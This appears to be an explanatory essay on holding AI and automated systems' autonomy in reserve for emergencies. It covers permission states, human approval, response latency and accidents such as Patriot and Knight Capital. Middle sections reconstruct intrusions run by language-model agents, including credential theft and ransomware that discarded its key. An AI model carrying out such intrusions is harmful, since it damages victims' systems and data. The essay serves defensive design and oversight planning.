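# Keeping AI autonomy switched off but ready for emergencies

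## What does it mean to keep an AI's autonomy off but ready?

Autonomy in reserve is an automated system's ability to act without a person's approval, which its owners have installed but keep switched off until someone or something activates it. It is used in computer security, large online services and weapons command. For example, a company might use an AI agent to watch its network for intruders. Normally, if the agent finds a laptop that an attacker seems to control, it may only recommend disconnecting the laptop, and an analyst decides whether to do so. Once the head of security declares an emergency, say because ransomware is spreading at three in the morning, the agent may disconnect machines itself.

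The agent runs the same software at three in the morning as it did at noon, but its permissions have changed. The declaration puts it into an emergency mode, a defined state in which a system may take actions that normally need approval. Disconnecting a laptop becomes a pre-authorised action, meaning people approved it in advance for stated conditions, so nobody needs to approve it at the time.

The example is invented, but it closely resembles a real case. In 2026 Microsoft described how its Defender security software isolated a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, 128 seconds after the first alert and without any action by an analyst. QNET leaves that ability on around the clock, while the company in the example wants it only for emergencies at night.

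### Autonomy, automation and capability

Autonomy here means a system's ability to choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Fixed automation runs set steps instead of choosing them. Many security teams own platforms that respond to alerts with predefined "playbooks". *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, gives guidance on these platforms. A playbook that isolates every machine on which a certain alert fires is fixed automation, even though it needs no approval. Real products combine autonomy and fixed automation. At QNET, Defender spent 102 of the 128 seconds connecting two alerts and selecting isolation as the most likely way to contain the attack. It then ran a stored playbook, the same one an analyst would have started by hand.

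A system's capability is what it could do if allowed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a separate decision that developers make. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on simple tasks with clear limits.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) turned this into a procedure in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They grade each agent on five levels of capability and five levels of allowed autonomy. Capability sets the highest level of autonomy the company could sensibly allow. The agent may work below that level, depending on the risk, whether people can reverse its actions, and how much the organisation is prepared to answer for. They compare this to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to ask first. In this scheme, keeping autonomy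 in reserve means deliberately setting an agent's allowed autonomy below what its capability would permit, and preparing a way to close that gap temporarily.

An agent's autonomy should count as "off" only if any command it isn't authorized to send would fail. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that instructions can steer an agent without creating an enforceable limit. Its example is a research agent that could compose a valid order to a stockbroker even though it isn't authorized to place one. Similarly, if the only thing stopping the security agent from disconnecting a laptop from the network is a line in its prompt telling it only to make recommendations, we can't rely on its autonomy being off.

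### Four states

| State | What is in place | What moves it to the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Not built | Nothing that could act | Someone builds or buys the software, installs it and connects it to what it would act on |
| Installed but off | Software that could act, without the authority to | Someone supplies the missing credentials and permissions |
| Armed | Everything except the last signal or command | That signal or command arrives |
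| Active | A system choosing and carrying out actions | A person or a timer ends it |

During the day, the security agent runs and makes recommendations, but its autonomy is off. Declaring an emergency turns that autonomy on. The declaration doesn't disconnect anything by itself, but the agent will then act on the next convincing sign of an intrusion. Someone who declares an emergency may think of it as giving an order, but in practice it removes the last person between a sensor and an action.

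Getting from "not built" to "installed" takes more work than it sounds. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, automatic containment requires Defender software on the devices, the right discovery setting and a recent enough client version. Disabling staff accounts also requires a sensor on the server that manages them and an account with permission to disable them. A team could hardly set all this up during an attack, and that is the main practical difference between having a reserve and intending to get one.

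Software that is switched off can become dormant code, which is still installed and can be triggered but is not in use. Until it is needed, its owners can also run it in shadow mode, where it receives live inputs and records what it would do but cannot act.

Arming depends mostly on credentials and permissions. An organisation can lock the powerful credentials away and release them through break-glass access, which bypasses normal approval in an emergency and which the organisation logs and reviews. Or it can let the agent hold the credentials all along, with a single setting as the only barrier to using them. The second design is quicker, but the barrier between off and armed is much weaker. Feng and colleagues make the related point, about risk ratings, that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something carries similar risks to one that does it unaided.

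Settings can also mislead administrators about which state a system is in. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* lists levels for each group of devices, from full automation to "semi" levels that require approval. But according to the setup instructions, automatic attack disruption goes ahead without manual approval at the semi level too. Only "no automated response" excludes a group from containment. An administrator who read the word "approval" could therefore wrongly assume that containment was off.

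Software architects have a standard pattern for switching an AI component on and off at run time, which CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, calls the *AI Mode Switcher*. Designers add a switch that lets the user or operator decide when the AI is in charge, rather than settling this in advance. The pattern also includes a guard that permits activation only under predefined conditions, an expert who can approve or override decisions in critical situations, and a fallback that returns the system to its earlier state. CSIRO names two drawbacks. The rest of the system has to be good enough to carry on without the AI, and frequent switching can hurt performance where responses must come in real time. The pattern's known uses are all vehicles (Tesla's driver assistance, Waymo's cars, a Baidu minibus), where the switch mainly lets a human take control back from the AI. With an AI held in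 reserve, the human would instead hand control to it during an emergency, probably with less practice at doing so.

### How much say people keep

A person can approve each of an AI system's actions before it happens, which is usually called having a human in the loop. The system can also act while being watched by a person who can stop it, often with a kill switch, a control that quickly disables a function or stops a system. In a third arrangement, nobody watches closely enough to intervene.

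A system that a human supervises and can stop still counts as autonomous. The US military's 2023 definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further intervention. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes that this includes weapons under an operator's supervision. US policy also doesn't require a human in the loop, although Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and commentators often cite such a rule.

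For AI agents the most widely used scale is the one from Feng and colleagues, which sorts agents by the role left to the user. They hold the model, its tools, the computer and the request constant (the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI) and vary only the role:

- **Operator:** the user plans and runs the work, and the agent helps on demand.
- **Collaborator:** both plan and work, and the user can take over any task.
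- **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks for feedback. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
- **Approver:** the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or when a consequential action needs a signature.
- **Observer:** the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch that stops everything.

Other scales can use these words for different parties. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists this scale beside an older one in which the "consultant" is the AI.

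Our analysts are approvers by day. At night they are close to observers, though they have more control than the scale's observer if they can reconnect a single laptop. The scale fits a system that stays at one level, but a reserve is a planned jump between levels. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would attest to the highest level at which an agent can operate. An assessor would therefore have to certify the security agent for its behaviour at night, even though it is more restricted by day.

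Approval is also a weaker check than it looks if the approver has stopped reading. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping among the open problems of the approver role, and usage data suggest that many people give up step-by-step approval when they can. By default, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which seems plausible, though people who no longer vet steps beforehand will also have more to interrupt.

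### Two errors that pull against each other

A reserve system can go wrong through inadvertent activation or failure on demand. Inadvertent activation is autonomous action that starts although no authorised person intended it. For example, someone might set the wrong flag, causing the agent to disconnect the payroll server. Failure on demand means that the system does not work, or works wrongly, when called on. Its credentials may have expired, or another program may undo its work. Microsoft warns customers that a routine job that re-enables all current employees' accounts could restore accounts that Defender has just disabled.

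Nuclear planners have faced this pair of errors for decades and call it the always/never dilemma. Weapons should always launch when ordered and never without authorisation. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) explains why reducing one error tends to increase the other. Delegating launch authority in advance speeds up the response but removes layers of authorisation, which makes an unwanted launch more likely. Adding oversight slows the response and gives an enemy a better chance of destroying the arsenal first.

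The closest nuclear parallel to a reserve is what Arceneaux calls conditional control, in which leaders hold authority centrally in peacetime and release it early in a crisis. He considers this more dangerous in a crisis than keeping authority central until late. One of his reasons, that preparing weapons may look like a threat, is specific to rival states. Another applies fairly well to computer networks, because the handover comes just as uncertainty spreads and people are most likely to misread events.

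Requiring a second person to confirm an alarm stops more false alarms, but it also blocks or delays more genuine ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one person wrongly approves a false alarm one time in ten and approves a genuine alarm in time nine times in ten. If two such people, acting independently, must both approve, false alarms get through one time in a hundred, but genuine alarms are approved in time only 81 times in a hundred.

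However, asking three people and acting when any two agree can avoid this trade-off. About 3 in 100 false alarms then get through and about 97 in 100 genuine ones succeed, both better than with a single confirmer. This requires three people to be awake at that hour and to judge independently. If all three are looking at the same faulty dashboard, most of the gain disappears.

Even when human confirmation works, each required approval lengthens activation latency, the time from the first sign of an emergency to the first useful autonomous action. The security company Darktrace (2022) described a customer that kept its response tool in a mode requiring human confirmation. One August morning, the tool flagged a connection for blocking at 6:36. Nobody approved the block before malware arrived at 6:59, probably because nobody was at work yet. Staff quarantined the machine at 8:54. Darktrace, which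 sells the tool, claims that unattended operation would have prevented the whole incident, but this was not tested. The customer's firewall also seems to have stopped the malware from reaching the customer's controllers, so the delay may have done little harm.

A single figure can obscure the same trade-off. Microsoft says it keeps Defender's threshold for isolating a device at 99% precision, so about 99 of every 100 devices Defender isolates should really be compromised. Precision doesn't measure how many compromised devices it misses. A stricter threshold would disrupt fewer innocent users but, other things equal, miss more attacks.

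### Why people keep it off, and why they keep it

The first reason to keep an AI's autonomy off is that it can make mistakes. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, advises using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agencies warn that agents may work faster than people can monitor them, and that when several agents contribute to a bad outcome, it is hard to tell which agent, or whose design, was responsible. A company that cannot trace an error is still liable for it. The agencies also call for human approval wherever errors would have serious consequences, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes system resets and the deletion of critical records among their examples.

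Microsoft, though, recommends full automation for Defender and has made it the default for many newer customers since August 2020, so a company that limits Defender's automation is being more cautious than Microsoft advises.

The obvious reason for such a company to keep the ability is speed, followed closely by scale. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that in an emergency, observations arrive faster than people can deal with them. The US Department of Defense directive in force until 2023 accounted for both by letting supervised autonomous weapons defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for manual control, though the weapons could not select humans as targets.

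The directive did not allow a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to start selecting targets by itself if it lost its communications link. Losing the link seems an even stronger reason to switch on reserve autonomy, because the system can no longer ask its operator what to do. But when the reserve is most useful, nobody can check whether it should have come on, and the department decided that for weapons this mattered more.

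Keeping autonomy in reserve is hard to reconcile with current security advice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends that autonomy grow only as confidence and assurance mature, whereas a reserve raises it in an emergency because it is needed. A ransomware attack doesn't make an agent more reliable, so the evidence that it can be trusted during one has to exist beforehand, from drills or from shadow mode. In at least one emergency field, that evidence doesn't exist yet. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) reviewed AI agents that analyse satellite images for crisis response, found no published shadow-mode study of any such agent, and concluded that the evidence supports them only as assistants.

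## How long does activation take, and how much time is there?

An agent with a good record in shadow mode is still no use if it is activated too late. Activation latency has five parts: detecting the first sign of trouble, understanding what it means, getting authority, starting the system, and acting. Starting the system includes supplying whatever it still lacks, usually credentials, current data or computing capacity. If the five parts must happen one after another, activation helps only when they take less time in total than is left until serious harm.

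### A worked example

Take the company whose security agent may disconnect laptops only after the head of security declares an emergency. Intruders get into a laptop at night, while the agent's autonomy is off. The minutes in this table are invented.

| Part | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | A strange login appears in the logs and sets off an alert | 2 |
| Understanding | The agent links the alert to two others and recommends disconnecting the laptop | 4 |
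| Getting authority | A phone call wakes the head of security, who logs in, reads the summary and declares an emergency | 20 |
| Starting | A vault releases the credentials and the agent refreshes its list of machines | 5 |
| Acting | The agent disconnects the laptop | 1 |
| Total | | 32 |

Suppose the intruders got in four minutes before the first sign and need 29 minutes from entry to reach a second machine. The company then has 25 minutes after the sign in which disconnecting the one laptop is enough, and it misses that deadline by seven minutes.

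Getting authority takes 20 minutes, longer than the other four parts combined. Halving those four would bring the total down to 26 minutes, one more than the 25 available. Starting the agent while the phone rings would instead bring the total to 27 minutes, and would give the agent live credentials before anyone had made a decision. Making the disconnection a pre-authorised action removes the 20 minutes, so activation takes 12 minutes and leaves 13 to spare.

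The answer also depends on which harm the company is trying to prevent. If the intruders need another five hours to encrypt the file servers, a 32-minute response is fast enough to save the servers, though by then the agent will have to disconnect more than one laptop.

### Cold, warm and hot standby

Engineers call a backup system cold, warm or hot depending on how much work remains before it can take over. A cold standby is installed but not running. A cold security agent would have to start up, fetch credentials, load a current list of machines and users, and find computing capacity, which may be scarce if the attack has hit the servers it runs on. A warm standby is running on fairly recent data but still lacks something it needs, such as permission to make changes. A hot standby follows live data and needs only the signal to take over, so it is armed. Shadow mode can keep an agent's data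 fresh while its credentials stay locked, so it is a good way to keep a system warm.

The supervisor who has to decide can also be cold, warm or hot. A cold supervisor is asleep or busy with something else, and does not know what the network looked like an hour ago. A warm one is awake, on call and briefed. A hot one has been following the alerts and could decide within seconds. Keeping a hot supervisor on duty at all times is expensive because covering the 168 hours in a week takes more than four full-time people.

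In the example, a hot agent would save at most five minutes, while the cold supervisor adds 20 minutes. The supervisor could shorten the delay by approving the request within a minute of waking up, but would then be approving it without the understanding that the approval was supposed to add.

### How fast attackers move

The two most quoted measures of attack speed both start when an intruder first gets in, but they stop at different events. CrowdStrike's Global Threat Report (2026) measures breakout time, which ends when the intruder moves onto another system. Among criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes (the figure used in the example above) and the fastest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. Theft can start before the intruder has spread very far. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes,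 warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in one of CrowdStrike's cases, theft began within four minutes of first access.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports how long it takes a group that has broken in to pass its access to a second group, which may then deploy ransomware. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Much of the drop comes from a change in how criminals divide the work. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection, so there is hardly anything left to hand over. The second group can start sooner, but the 22 seconds don't include the time it needs to do damage. The pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

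Google Cloud (2026) nonetheless concludes from the hand-off figure that human-speed triage is obsolete. Human triage may well be too slow for many attacks, but this figure can't show that, because it measures the time until one attacker hands off to another, not the time until harm.

Slow detection appears to be another bottleneck. Mandiant reports that median dwell time, how long intruders are present before anyone detects them, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. In the typical case, then, intruders had two weeks before defenders could begin to respond, and a faster approval process would have made little difference. Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent warnings of a second intrusion, which would let defenders respond sooner.

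CrowdStrike and Mandiant both sell protection against fast attacks, and they base their averages on the cases that reach them, so those averages may not hold for companies in general. Kutscher does say that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, which goes against the company's sales pitch.

### An AI-run intrusion, minute by minute

By May 2026, at least one such case had timings to the second. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) reconstructs an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May. The attacker got in through a known flaw in marimo, a programming notebook running on a server anyone on the internet could reach. The attacker then stole cloud credentials, used them to fetch a login key, and used the key to enter a gateway server with access to an internal database.

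| Time (UTC) | What the attacker did | Time left before the last database query |
|---|---|---|
| 18:23:45 | Ran the first command on the notebook server | 69 minutes |
| 18:24:14 | Began searching for credentials | 68 minutes |
| 19:26:31 | First used a stolen cloud key | 6 minutes |
| 19:30:30 | Logged in to the gateway server | 113 seconds |
| 19:32:01 | Copied a table of credentials | 22 seconds |
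| 19:32:23 | Requested six tables in one go | 0 |

Clark infers from the command record that a language model was composing the commands during the final stage. The commands came from six addresses and used guessed table names, with no evidence of what the database was for. Among them was a note to self in Chinese, roughly "see what else we can do". This combination would be odd for either a prepared script or a person typing.

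Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the timestamps span nearly 69 minutes. The attacker seems to have done nothing visible for 48 of those minutes, between leaving the notebook server and first using a stolen key, so the AI's speed mattered mostly at the end.

The time a defender had to respond depends on which event triggered the first alert. If it was the first command, the 32-minute response in the worked example would have succeeded with time to spare. If it was the use of the stolen key, the defender had six minutes, which is too short to wake anyone up. If it was the gateway login, the defender had 113 seconds, and even the automatic response at QNET, which Microsoft reported took 128 seconds, would have been too slow.

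The response would also have needed the right target. The attacker made 12 calls to the cloud provider from 11 addresses in 22 seconds, so blocking one address would have achieved little. Revoking the stolen cloud key before the attacker used it to fetch the login key would probably have stopped the attack there.

In July, Sysdig reported an attacker it named JadePuffer, which shows how quickly an agent can recover from a mistake. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls it the first documented ransomware operation that a language model drove from end to end. The agent created an administrator account on a configuration server, tried to log in and failed. Thirty-one seconds later it sent corrected code that deleted and rebuilt the account, and 11 seconds after that it logged in. A defence that breaks one step of an attack to give people time to investigate would have given them less than a minute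 here.

The same agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items and dropped the original tables. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the items even by paying. A response after this point could have limited further damage, but not undone the damage already done. Clark gives no total duration for the operation. Sysdig's references to a "jail" and planted text suggest that the server the agent first entered was a decoy, in which case nobody there was trying to stop it.

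Other AI-assisted attacks leave more time. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, describes a ransomware intrusion that took just under ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks. But a person still set the objectives and made the consequential decisions, so this attacker also had a human in the loop. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* describes an AI-run attack so noisy that existing detections caught it. Sysdig, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos are also all security vendors, though Sophos is arguing for defences that customers may already have.

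### How fast defenders respond

The QNET and Darktrace cases are at opposite extremes of defenders' response times. At QNET, understanding the attack and choosing a response took 102 of the 128 seconds. Getting authority took no time because QNET had approved the action in advance. At Darktrace's customer, staff quarantined the machine 138 minutes after the tool's first flag, and nearly all of that time was spent waiting for a person.

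QNET's response was well within CrowdStrike's 29-minute average, but the other customer's was far too slow. Neither would have beaten the 27-second breakout. Even a 138-minute response could have helped in the ten-hour intrusion that Unit 42 investigated, provided the alert came early. Microsoft and Darktrace each chose a case that makes unattended operation look good, so the two cases are weak evidence of how long triage, approval and containment usually take.

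### USS Stark

Approval is not always the slowest step in activation. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter hit the American frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx close-in gun, which could engage incoming missiles automatically, never fired.

The official investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has released with many passages blacked out, allows a rough breakdown of the delay:

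- **20:58:** The ship's radar picked up the fighter. The crew already knew from other US forces that it was coming.
- **21:03:** A radar operator asked to send the standard radio warning. The tactical action officer, who was in charge of the combat centre, answered "No, wait".
- **21:05:** The fighter turned towards the ship. Nobody in the combat centre noticed.
- **21:07:** The officer saw the turn and began to respond. The first missile was already on its way.
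- **21:09:** The first missile hit. The second followed 20 to 30 seconds later.

Understanding the threat took about nine of the eleven minutes. The crew on watch had assumed that the fighter would pass by harmlessly, as Iraqi aircraft routinely did. Starting the equipment was quicker. A sailor armed the launchers for chaff, which confuses a missile's radar, in about 45 seconds. The crew didn't need permission from outside the ship, because the rules of engagement already allowed it to defend itself against an imminent attack.

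The two officers who could have taken over were not ready to do so, for different reasons. The captain knew that an Iraqi aircraft was approaching on an attack profile, but when the combat centre called, he was neither in his cabin nor on the bridge. The executive officer was in the combat centre for about five minutes before the first hit and had written authority to direct the tactical action officer in an emergency, but had not asked what was happening.

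According to the investigation, the gun was in "stand-by" throughout the attack. Its operator had gone to the toilet at about 20:50 without telling the officers in charge, and nobody else switched the gun even to its manual anti-air mode. The captain believed the ship was at readiness condition "yellow", while the tactical action officer and the weapons control officer believed it was at "white".

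The released findings don't explain why the gun was in stand-by. The captain, Glenn Brindel, gave a partial explanation three days after the attack, in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He said the crew normally kept the gun out of automatic because it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile. This is the always/never dilemma on a single ship, and the worry was sensible because friendly aircraft flew overhead every day. But it doesn't explain why the gun was in stand-by instead of manual.

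Brindel also said that the crew was switching the gun from manual to automatic when the missile struck, which contradicts the investigation. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* gives a third version, in which the gun was off until the crew put it in stand-by at 21:08. The Navy's finding deserves the most weight because its investigators cross-examined the participants.

According to the Naval Institute's analysis, automatic mode might have saved the ship if the crew had also turned it, because the missiles came in near the edge of the gun's field of fire. The analysis also describes how a better-prepared crew responded without firing when an Iraqi fighter approached the destroyer Coontz three days earlier. At 39 miles the crew asked the fighter to identify itself, and while waiting for an answer they turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed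 the chaff. The fighter never turned towards them. Coontz's crew had, in effect, moved from warm to hot at the first ambiguous sign, using steps they could easily reverse.

### Does human review guarantee defeat?

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, argues that in some cyber operations a human review step now ensures that the defender loses. The strongest form of the argument is that AI can cut the time needed to detect and understand an attack to almost nothing, but as long as a person decides how to respond, the total response time can't be shorter than the time that person needs. Better tools and training can bring the defender closer to that minimum but not below it, while an attacker who lets software decide can act faster.

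Reviewers can't solve this by working faster, because they lose the speed that was the reason for using the AI if they redo its analysis, and add delay without much safety if they don't. The article's example is a Microsoft programme, which ProPublica reported on in 2025, in which US staff entered changes to government cloud systems on behalf of more skilled engineers in China. The US staff often didn't understand what they were entering.

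I think the core of this is right, but the conclusion holds only for a fairly narrow set of cases. The harm has to arrive faster than a prepared person can decide, automatic action has to be able to prevent it, and existing defences have to be unable to. A 27-second breakout probably meets these conditions, but an average one, at 29 minutes, doesn't if the supervisor is on hot standby.

The article relies heavily on a different measure, the time from the disclosure of a software flaw to its first known exploitation. According to the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by a coalition of security researchers, the mean fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. That is a good reason to approve patches faster. But Kutscher estimates that the mean time to exploit has reached minus seven days, meaning that attackers routinely strike before a patch exists. Removing the reviewer doesn't help in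 those cases, because there is no patch to approve yet.

The main reply is that only reversible actions need to skip review. The agent can disconnect a laptop at once, and a person can decide afterwards whether to reconnect it. Wiping the laptop can wait, because the intruder can't spread from a disconnected laptop. Much of this is already in the article, which calls for rules that separate reversible from irreversible actions and contained from uncontained effects.

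Rough arithmetic shows how strong the reply can be. Suppose that wrongly disconnecting a laptop loses one hour of one employee's work, and that a successful ransomware attack stops 500 employees from working for a 40-hour week, a loss of 20,000 hours. If disconnecting the laptop would stop the attack, it is worth doing without review even when the chance of a real attack is only about 1 in 20,000. Disconnecting all 500 laptops for an hour is also reversible, but it would lose 500 hours of work, which is too much to risk on a weak suspicion. The chance of a real attack would have to be at least about 1 in 40.

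Whether the effects of a disconnection can be reversed also depends on what the machine does. Staff can reconnect a server that controls a chemical process, but they can't necessarily undo what happened in the plant while the server was offline. An attacker who knows that the agent disconnects machines on suspicion could also fake suspicious activity to trick the agent into causing damage. So the company has to decide in advance which machines the agent may disconnect and how many at once.

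The reply is much weaker for actions that can't be undone. The Stark's crew could safely have sent a warning, turned the ship or armed the chaff much earlier, but putting the gun in automatic risked shooting down a friendly aircraft. With an action like that, the crew still has to choose between speed and review, and preparation can only shorten the review.

Review can also slow the attacker down. In the intrusion Unit 42 investigated, the attacker tried to plant backdoors in the files that define the victim's cloud systems. Branch protection, a setting that blocks unapproved changes to shared code, stopped the attempt. Unit 42 recommends both automated containment and mandatory code review by more than one person. A company can do both by letting its agent cut off access within seconds while making everyone, including intruders, wait for approval before changing its infrastructure.

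## How does a system that is meant to be off come to act?

Most ways to make a switched-off system start faster also leave fewer steps before it can act, so a mistake can set it off more easily.

Official papers on two accidents, one military and one financial, describe step by step how a system was activated inadvertently. Neither accident involved a language model. The military accident involved Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, which counts as autonomous under the US military's definition because it has an automatic mode that selects and engages targets by itself. The financial accident involved a fixed automated function that ruined a morning's trading at Knight Capital.

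### Patriot, 2003

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an early system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, was told by one of the contractor's engineers that they had adapted Safeguard's logic. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and friendly aircraft are easier to mistake for threats.

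Early studies, in which Hawley took part, found the automatic mode too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode. The Army kept it installed in reserve because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for people to work through each engagement, so Patriot crews switched to automatic. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no accidents, and the Army was very pleased with Patriot. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, but he couldn't persuade the people developing the system and its training to be more careful.

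Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) describes how crews changed "by degrees" from operating the system to supervising it. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects it detected, but this information didn't reach operator training. The culture around the system instead emphasised "trusting the system without question". The original reason for keeping automatic mode off still applied, but the Army no longer acted on it.

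During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot air-defense battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, and shot it down. Commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently so that someone would check again before the next launch. No launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

The second accident happened under this arrangement:

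1. Electromagnetic interference produced a radar track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare.
3. The batteries under him were in automatic mode. He either didn't know this or forgot it.
4. The first available launcher fired.
5. The interceptor's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F-18 instead, and destroyed it.

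Three airmen died in the two incidents. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the system misclassified the F-18 itself as a ballistic missile, while in his later account it fired at a false missile track.

The director's order to return the launchers to ready gave the batteries the last thing they needed to fire, because a track was already waiting. A few minutes earlier, with no track on the screen, the order would have done only what he intended. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

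### Rare mistakes among many friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. Even at that low rate, 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) hit its own side, because almost everything in the sky was friendly. Patriot's precision, the measure Microsoft quotes for Defender, was 82%.

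A security agent has the same problem. Almost everything that happens on a company's network is harmless, so a large share of the agent's alarms can be false even if it very rarely misreads an event. The problem gets worse the longer the agent stays armed, because there are more harmless events to misread while the number of real attacks may hardly change.

The board also found that the system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, and that weak communications could leave a battery "very much alone". It thought Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks, which didn't occur in this war, and recommended giving operators more control.

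### Why the crew didn't stop it

In automatic mode, the human safeguard is the crew, who must notice a mistake and intervene in time. The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre described the difficulty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley thinks it is, in many respects, unreasonable to ask people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. They struggle to stay alert when nothing happens for hours. When something happens, they are slow to notice it and need time to work out what is going on. After the system has behaved correctly for a long time, they also come to see checking as a waste of effort.

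Training could have helped, but the Army's own inquiry criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Personnel practices also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. By the same logic, a company shouldn't count an analyst watching a dashboard as a barrier unless it has tested whether that analyst can spot and stop a wrong action in time.

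Hawley had warned about this for years before the accidents, so he has some stake in the explanation. But the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. An officer who had worked on the Army's investigation told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

### The correction went too far the other way

After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each shot then needed specific Air Force approval, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for it.

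In Hawley's view, this took Patriot out of combat. The batteries launched nothing more during that phase of the war, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. After two inadvertent activations, the military accepted a high risk that the system would fail when needed. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

The Army also added checks to engagement decisions and began teaching crews to question the system's output. According to Hawley, mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

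### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a function it had stopped using in 2003. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

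The function, called Power Peg, was part of a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Staff switched it on by setting a flag, a yes-or-no marker, on an order. It stopped when a counter showed that the customer had all the shares they had ordered.

When Knight stopped using Power Peg, it left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that tracked filled shares to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg. Power Peg could still start, but it would no longer stop once an order was filled.

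In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag.

- **From 27 July:** Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.
- **1 August, 8:01 a.m.:** As early orders came in, an internal system began emailing staff about an error it described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
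- **After the market opened:** Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market.
- **While staff looked for the fault:** Knight stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. This left Knight owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. Knight eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

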